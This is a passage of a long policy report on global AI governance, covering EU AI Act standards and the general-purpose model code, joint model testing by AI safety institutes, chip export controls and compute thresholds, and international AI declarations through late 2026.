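A second ruling, on 21 April 2026, concerned ISO directly. A Dutch foundation that works against youth smoking wanted regulators to enforce the EU's limits on cigarette emissions, which companies measure using ISO methods. The court ruled that people affected by such a law must be able to read the methods for free. The EU would have to bear the cost, according to *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026).

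These rulings help anyone who has to obey the law, but they could make a global AI standard harder to achieve. ISO loses sales if the EU writes an ISO standard into law and everyone in Europe can then read it without paying. The EU can compensate ISO or write its own text, but writing its own would move it further from the standards used in the rest of the world.

### A code for general-purpose models

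The ten areas in the Commission's request concern high-risk systems. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. Providers can instead use a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts chosen by the Commission began drafting it in autumn 2024, took comments from nearly 1,000 participants and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

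The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by a compute threshold. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code. Meta had refused, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the code's commitments. Each provider must decide who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is effective. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The Commission published a whole report on interpreting this commitment, which suggests that the wording leaves much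 to judgment.

A provider can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, but the code does not give the presumption of conformity. It may still matter a good deal in practice. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the Commission's AI Office could enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Providers that have not signed the code have to explain in some other way how they meet the same duties.

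The experts finished the code in less than a year, while CEN and CENELEC took more than three years from the Commission's request to their first harmonised standard. The comparison is a little unfair to the standards bodies, because the code did not need a vote by national bodies and does not have to be precise enough to support a legal presumption.

### Global standards and who writes them

The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses around the world, thinks Europe should avoid writing its own AI standards where it can. In a policy paper, it argues that regional standards should be compatible with those of ISO and IEC and, where possible, identical. Companies that face several slightly different standards pay for each of them, and small firms can least afford this. Countries with different laws can also use a shared standard to check compliance in the same way, without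 first agreeing on the laws.

ICC is right about the cost of duplication, and the EU can avoid some of it. An agreement with ISO lets CEN adopt international texts in full, and many of the European AI standards draw on ISO and IEC work. But a common text helps only if it does what the law requires. ISO/IEC 42001 was not written to protect job applicants from a faulty program, and adopting it unchanged would have given providers a legal presumption they had not earned. The companies ICC represents also have an interest in the outcome. In Schmidt and Steingress's French data, only the largest exporters gained from harmonised standards.

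Critics also complain that companies dominate the drafting at every level. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of the European AI committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Taking part is expensive, as Büthe and Mattli pointed out long before AI standards existed, but a large technology company can pay someone to attend meetings for years.

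The committee's 17 partner or liaison organisations include trade unions and consumer groups, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. They can comment on drafts, but only the national bodies vote. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped to draft EN 18286 from the start and welcomed the result in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

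Counting members does not reveal who shaped the text. An engineer from a software company may know more than anyone else about how AI systems fail, and may also be protecting an employer. Outsiders can rarely find out, because most standards bodies publish little about who proposed or drafted a standard, as Roberts and Ziosi note.

This secrecy is harder to defend when the text becomes part of the law. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

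### Settled and unsettled questions

Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies should stop trying to keep up with the newest AI. ISO and IEC are suited to "trailing-edge" questions, which experts already understand well, because they have broad membership, careful procedures and a good reputation with governments. They want newer, faster organisations to write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" questions, such as which prompts to use when testing a model. Candidates include government AI institutes, MLCommons (an engineering consortium that publishes AI tests) and the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading developers). Formal partnerships would keep the two groups' standards consistent and make it harder for companies to shop around for the easiest rules.

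Their main example, fairness in language models, also shows why some questions are not purely technical. If two groups of 100 people apply for jobs, and 50 in the first group and 25 in the second are qualified, a program that picks every qualified person and nobody else selects 50 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second. To select equal shares, it must turn away qualified people from the first group or accept unqualified people from the second. Engineers can measure both kinds of fairness but have no special authority to decide which one a country should prefer.

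The European record since then broadly supports the proposal. CEN and CENELEC first finished a standard on quality management, a subject that standards bodies have worked on for decades, and were slower with risk and trustworthiness. But one case study cannot show that the division works everywhere, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that fairness is representative. The proposal also does not specify who decides when a question is settled. If companies have too much influence in ISO, they could have even more in a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all companies.

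### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have created some of these newer organisations. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models, and others followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

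The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts not in a given text. They wanted to learn whether their results were comparable, and found that small differences in method could change a score.

Such a difference can be large. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 10 percent of the time. An institute that asks once will record a failure 10 percent of the time. One that asks five times and counts any harmful answer as a failure will record one 41 percent of the time, because the chance of five safe answers in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Governments that read only these two figures could easily conclude that the institutes had tested different models.

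Even with identical methods, two institutes' scores can differ by chance, by about 8 percentage points if each uses 100 prompts on a model that refuses 90 percent of them. With 1,000 prompts each, this margin falls to less than 3 points.

The second exercise, in 2025, tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied between languages and types of harm. The reliability of the scoring varied too, because an AI model used as a judge did not always agree with human reviewers. A third exercise focused on how to test AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, rather than on ranking them.

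These results matter for any agreement under which countries accept each other's AI tests, because countries would need common rules on prompts, the number of attempts, translation and scoring before they could trust a foreign result. Agreeing on these rules is close to a pure coordination problem, and the institutes have made real progress on it. Even with a common method, governments would still have to decide what score is good enough.

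Two of the network's new institutes also changed purpose quickly. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The center still tests models for national security risks, but the United States did not take part in the second or third joint exercise.

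In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The United States was still a member, which is some evidence that technical cooperation can outlast a change of government. But staying required very little of it, because no member had promised to act on a test result.

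## Rules on AI chips and computing power, 1949 to 2026

Unlike joint tests, which cost governments little, an agreement to withhold advanced technology costs every seller some income. If Japan refuses to sell China a chipmaking machine and the Netherlands sells a similar one, Japan loses the order and China still gets a machine. Export controls therefore pose an enforcement problem, which governments have tried to manage since 1949 with common lists of restricted goods.

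### Common lists of restricted goods

In November 1949 the United States and its European allies agreed to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Without a treaty, the members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and each applied the lists to communist countries through its own licensing law.

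CoCom worked by consensus, which made it strict about goods already on its lists. If a West German company wanted to sell a listed computer to Hungary, its government had to ask the other members for an exception, and any member could block it. But the committee could not inspect anyone. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after telling Japanese officials they were a simpler model. In 1988 the US Congress banned the company's products for three years, and Japan tightened its own controls.

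American pressure was less effective when allies disagreed with the policy itself. President Ronald Reagan had banned American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and in June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and licensees. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November.

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members still set common lists by consensus, but each decides alone whether to license a sale, and the others cannot veto it. They tell each other about some of the licences they refuse.

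In CoCom, one member's objection could stop the sale of a listed good, but in Wassenaar it can only keep a new good off the list. Wassenaar's consensus rule therefore protects sellers of new technology. It also gives Russia a veto over controls that other members might want to use against it, which became a serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Some members have responded by adopting the same controls outside Wassenaar. In September 2024 the United States added controls on advanced chip technology and other items, in a rule whose title described them as consistent with those of "International Partners" (Semiconductor Industry Association, *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR*, 2024). Countries that adopt equivalent controls can receive many of these goods without an American licence. Russia can't block this arrangement, but each government can leave it by changing its own law.

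The same method had already worked for chipmaking tools. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese rivals could take their customers, and in January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July. The Netherlands did the same in September for the more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for these machines. Neither government named China in its rule.

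The three countries could agree without a standing committee because they supplied most of the important tools between them. The United States could also claim authority over foreign machines that contained American technology, so the other two would not have been completely free to sell without an agreement. Still, the three countries' controls do not match exactly, and American senators were still considering proposals to align allied restrictions in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

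### Counting the work of training

Laws on AI models and export rules on chips both measure arithmetic. The laws count FLOP, the total number of operations a developer used to train a model, while the export rules use total processing performance (TPP), a rating of how fast a chip can work.

In an executive order of October 2023, President Joe Biden asked developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and South Korea have since used the same threshold. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that.

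| | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, alongside other criteria |
| Duties began | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Main effect | The law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" | Developers must publish safety information, and the largest must also publish a safety framework | Developers must assess and reduce risks |

These thresholds were still in force in early December 2026. The EU's postponement of other duties did not affect its rules for the largest models (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). A provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP (WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025)). The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's abilities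 do not create such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)).

South Korea's law has had less practical effect. When it took effect in January, the government believed that no model anywhere met the law's criteria. The government also promised at least a year without investigations or fines. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,300 (The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

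The European Commission (2025) sets out two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method starts from the machines:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved

The architecture method starts from the model. It is built from parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each parameter usually takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when training adjusts the model, so

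FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below those of California and South Korea.

The shortcut can give a badly wrong figure for a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's limit. Using 671 billion by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model in the wrong legal category.

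The two methods can also disagree about the same training run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again, which can raise the number of operations per parameter and token from six to eight. A measure of everything the chips did includes this repeated work, but the usual formula leaves it out. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the EU allows an error of 30 percent, slightly less than the resulting gap of a third. Even that allowance is large near the threshold, since the true figure behind a reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

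Legislators also have to decide which computing counts toward a threshold. The EU includes fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model, and the production of artificial training data (PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). California's law counts later fine-tuning but does not mention artificial data. Under EU law, a company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*). For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

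A common formula would remove most of these differences, and agreeing on one is close to a coordination problem. But it would not make FLOP a good measure of danger. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 1.25 × 10²⁵, which would fall below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶.

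### Rating the power of a chip

TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by eight gives a TPP of about 15,832. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

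American rules control data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. They also control chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 (ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*). Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density limit, a designer could split a powerful chip into several smaller ones to avoid the controls. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres is below the 4,800 limit but has a density of 10, so it still needs a licence.

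Companies design chips to fit export limits. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and kept selling them to China. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, removed the connection test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Customs officials can learn much more about an AI chip from its total processing performance (TPP) than from the common customs code, but designers can use any specification to work out what to avoid.

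TPP is based on the manufacturer's peak figures, so an official can calculate it from a data sheet before a sale. FLOP depends on what a developer does with the chips afterwards, sometimes in another country. This makes TPP much easier to check, but a chip's TPP is the same whatever the chip is used for.

### A tier for every country

Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. He said this was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity in early 2024.

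In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted all the world's countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany | Few restrictions |
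| 2 | Everyone else, about 120 countries | Likely approval up to a national quota, then likely refusal |
| 3 | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Likely refusal |

Each Tier 2 country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 advanced chips. It could double this quota if its government gave the US government certain assurances (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer each year, did not need a licence. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so it set thresholds in both TPP and training operations.

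The offer of a larger quota resembled Prussia's bargaining with its neighbours one at a time. But the tiers did not fit existing common markets. Ten EU members were in Tier 1, while the other 17, including Poland, were in Tier 2. Goods move freely between Germany and Poland, so American officials would have had to enforce the chip rules at a border with no customs checks.

Companies quickly objected. A trade group for technology firms warned that the rule could fragment supply chains, and Nvidia complained that it covered hardware already common in gaming computers, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Nvidia and the trade group's members sell such technology, so their objections were predictable, but the rule also harmed diplomatic relations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it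 would not enforce the rule. Its reasons included tensions with countries in the "second-tier", according to Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

### The rule of November 2026

The United States did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, when it issued a new rule on renting computing power. Because it was an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period closes in January.

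The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the seller knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese company's Irish subsidiary is covered. The rule has no general tiers or national quotas. For a server maker selling to a data centre in Finland, the process works roughly as follows.

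1. The server maker asks the data centre how it checks its customers and whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them.
2. It adds up the TPP available to restricted companies across the data centre and any sites linked to it. Sites count as linked if they work as a single pool.
3. If the total is above 12 million, it applies for a licence, and officials decide case by case.
4. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.
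5. If the data centre later rents more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, it has to seek authorisation itself, even if someone else imported the chips.

Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by shops and social media companies, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. The supplier also has to check who its direct customer is working for. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit covers a foreign company that trains models for a Chinese one. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

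The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them, because American officials see a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Exporters now need a licence for about 45 destinations, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In the five new countries, recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates, which already faced controls, has a presumption of approval. Being able to grant such terms one country at a time gives the United States considerable bargaining power.

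Chip designers also face new limits. A foundry that makes certain advanced chips now needs a licence if the United States has not approved or authorised the chips' designer. Companies based in Israel cannot obtain authorised status, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department had the authority to do this. Congress gave it authority over exports of goods, software and technology. The department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority to cloud computing. The House passed the bill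 in January 2026, but it has not become law.

The government's best defence is probably that it mainly regulates chips, not computing services. A seller exports a physical chip, and Congress has long let officials restrict exports based on how the buyer will use the goods. This defence is weaker for a data centre that lawfully imported its chips years ago and has only changed its customers. The government treats that change as a new transfer of the chips, although they have not moved.

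A second dispute concerns an October 2023 rule on chips exported "for an entity" from a restricted country. The department now says this phrase always covered data centres where such a company used more than half of the computing power, and it has asked violators to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the claim that renting computing power to China was illegal all along, since the government had not enforced the rule this way before.

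The two tests can catch very different businesses. A data centre that rents 700 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company provides only 11.1 million TPP, but it fails the older test because the customer uses 70 percent of its capacity. A data centre that rents out 800 of its 10,000 H100s provides 12.7 million TPP and needs a licence under the new rule, although the customer uses only 8 percent of its capacity.

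### How much training fits under the limit

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed 12 million TPP. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training project might achieve 40 percent of that. Together, the chips would then perform 758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. They would need about 33 million seconds, or 382 days, to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

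The choice of chip matters less than the other assumptions, as the table below shows. Because TPP already includes speed, the limit allows fewer chips if they are faster. If a chip's TPP is the same at every bit length, 12 million TPP always gives 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second divided by the bit length, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ for 16-bit numbers.

| Assumption changed | Days of training |
|---|---|
| None (758 H100s, 16-bit numbers, 40 percent of peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP) | 382 |
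| Chips achieve 30 percent of peak speed | 509 |
| Chips achieve 50 percent of peak speed | 305 |
| Developer trains with 8-bit numbers | 191 |
| 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s instead of H100s | 577 |
| Target of 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,817 |

The B300 is slower here because its high TPP, about 54,000, comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers it is only a little more than twice as fast as an H100, yet it uses more than three times as much of the limit. Two companies with the same TPP can therefore differ quite a bit in their ability to train a model.

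On these assumptions, a Chinese company that stayed at the limit in one data centre would need more than ten years to reach the Californian threshold. The limit still allows useful work. In about four months, the same chips could perform as many operations as DeepSeek used to train V3. They could also run finished models for customers, which doesn't count towards any of the training thresholds.

The calculation also assumes one data centre or one linked group. A company could perhaps rent just under 12 million TPP from each of ten unrelated operators. It could not easily use all ten for one large training run without linking them, but it could run separate experiments or serve customers from each. Lawyers will have to establish whether the limit applies to each customer or to all restricted customers of a data centre together, since their published summaries disagree.

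### What hardware can verify

Governments can verify where a chip is more easily than who is using it. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at most about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of the computer. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a computer in Singapore. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away.

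A location check works only if the reply carries a signature from a secret key inside the chip. Otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for the chip. Nvidia has developed optional software to check the location of its chips, and American senators are considering proposals to track chips after sale. A location check could help detect smuggling, but it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, which the new limit is meant to control.

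Some AI chips, including the H100, can produce a signed record of the basic software they are running. Someone who trusts the manufacturer can use this record to check that nobody has tampered with the software. No widely used chip gives an inspector a tamper-proof count of the operations it performed for each customer. Even with such a count, an inspector would learn little without knowing who really owned the customer and which chips were working together.

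Electricity use is a cruder clue. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to pass the new limit draw about 1 megawatt. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but a group of chips large enough to need a licence could use a tenth of that. An official reading the meter at a 100-megawatt centre would not notice that load. Malaysia now intends to make data centres disclose their power use and their imports of AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The import figures are likely to be more useful.

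The new rule therefore relies mostly on paperwork and occasional inspections. American agents and Singapore police have visited Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and later handed the lead in the criminal case to the Justice Department. The case was still open in November 2026.

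A two-year delay in detecting cheating would make an agreement between states harder to sustain. In the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, cooperation lasts only if states value next year's payoff at 0.5 or more of this year's when cheating is detected after one year, and at about 0.71 or more when it is detected after two. A compute treaty would therefore need faster checks than those in the Megaspeed case, preferably ones that do not depend on the seller's records.

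### A licensing border and a common tariff

Renting chips in Malaysia resembles routing goods through low-tariff Baden in 1824. The German states later made that detour pointless by adopting a common external tariff. The United States has instead tried to apply its own controls to every data centre that uses its chips.

| | German customs union | US chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who could change it | All members together | The US government alone |
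| Who applied it | Members' customs services | Sellers and data centres, under American law |
| What other countries received | Revenue and duty-free trade | Access to advanced chips |
| Checks on compliance | Officials posted to other members | Company records and inspections |

The United States can move faster by acting alone. It did not need Malaysia's agreement to restrict that country's access to chips, and it could respond to remote access without waiting for 42 countries to amend a common list. But other governments have less reason to help enforce a rule if they had no part in making it and receive none of the revenue. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply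 chains, is more cooperative but does not give partners joint control of the licences.

A rule that one government can make alone is also easy for it to change. The Diffusion Rule was never enforced. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell some chips directly to China. Ten months later, the same agency made renting chips harder. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported that Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, attributed the November rule to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, who had resigned the week before after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. A company that plans a data centre for ten years can't rely on such a rule the way a Saxon merchant could rely on a tariff that needed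 every member's consent to change.

Prussia's leverage was weakest over Hanover, which had its own coast. A country that can buy good Chinese chips is in a similar position. In May 2025 the United States warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere risked breaking American export rules, because their design or production might have involved American technology. This guidance, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, was in effect an attempt to cut off the Chinese alternative too. Its success will depend partly on whether Huawei can make enough chips for foreign buyers, and on whether their governments are more willing to defy Washington than European governments were in 1982.

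## Declarations and blocs on AI, 2023 to 2026

While the United States was writing its chip rules alone, governments were signing joint declarations on AI. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories, including the United States and China, committed to little beyond more research and meetings.

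Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code came out of talks they had begun that year in Hiroshima. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

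The agreement between Washington and Beijing soon weakened. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries including China and India signed a declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain refused, as Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reported. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against rules that would strangle the technology. Britain objected that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

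The table covers the main texts since Bletchley.

| Text | Who signed or agreed | Notable absentees | Common standard | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments and the EU | China | Voluntary code for companies | OECD publishes companies' own answers |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | None | Nobody |
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | None at first | None | Panel reviews research, not states |
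| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries, including China and Russia | United States | None announced | Nobody announced |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 members, including the United States and China | Countries outside the G20 | Support for open standards, none named | Nobody |
| Finland–Norway call, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France | Asks governments to coordinate them | Proposes an institution |
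| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta | Promises a common framework for evaluations | Nobody yet |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | United States and 9 partners | China, every EU country | Shared definitions of what to protect | Nobody |

Signers face no stated penalty for breaking any of these texts, except possibly the agreement behind China's organisation. Official Chinese reports on that agreement do not mention a penalty.

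### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Neither can set standards or inspect laboratories. Each year the panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without recommending particular policies. Governments scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

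The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February 2026 and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 countries voted in favour.

### Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea also signed the founding declaration, while the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries, and that the group was not meant to isolate anyone (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*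 (2026)). The concern about dependence had some basis, because in 2025 China had answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries.

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. They agreed to protect sensitive technology, whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks.

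The declaration's signers promised to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. The declaration does not list any chips, materials or ports. CoCom's members at least had common lists of restricted goods, but two signers of this declaration could accept all of it and still license different exports. Five working groups are supposed to fill in the details, and officials at the signing discussed what they could deliver in six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

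The signers did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, which according to a footnote means "artificial intelligence" for some participants.

Asked about the declaration the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines. China had by then founded its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to create, with headquarters in Shanghai, when they signed an agreement there on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders.

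Xi Jinping, China's president, said the organisation answered a call from the Global South, the poorer countries with little say in AI so far. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. In a speech the next day, he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's argument is reasonable, since poorer countries have had little influence in older standards bodies. But as a founder and the host of the headquarters, China will presumably have more influence than most members.

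WAICO's members have reversed the "standards first" order. The telegraph union had common instruments and charges for three years before its members agreed to a permanent bureau. WAICO has a headquarters and an aim, that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. It has not announced any technical standards, though it may write some later. For now, members don't have to change how their companies build or test AI.

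### Three texts in ten weeks

At a meeting in North Carolina that ended on 2 September 2026, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed an American text called the Carolina Principles. They agreed to apply each sector's existing rules to new technologies "where appropriate", and to write new rules only for problems that the existing ones cannot address (MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*). Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that, under the principles, governments should also avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI and consider what is lost when useful products are delayed. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles for formal adoption in December.

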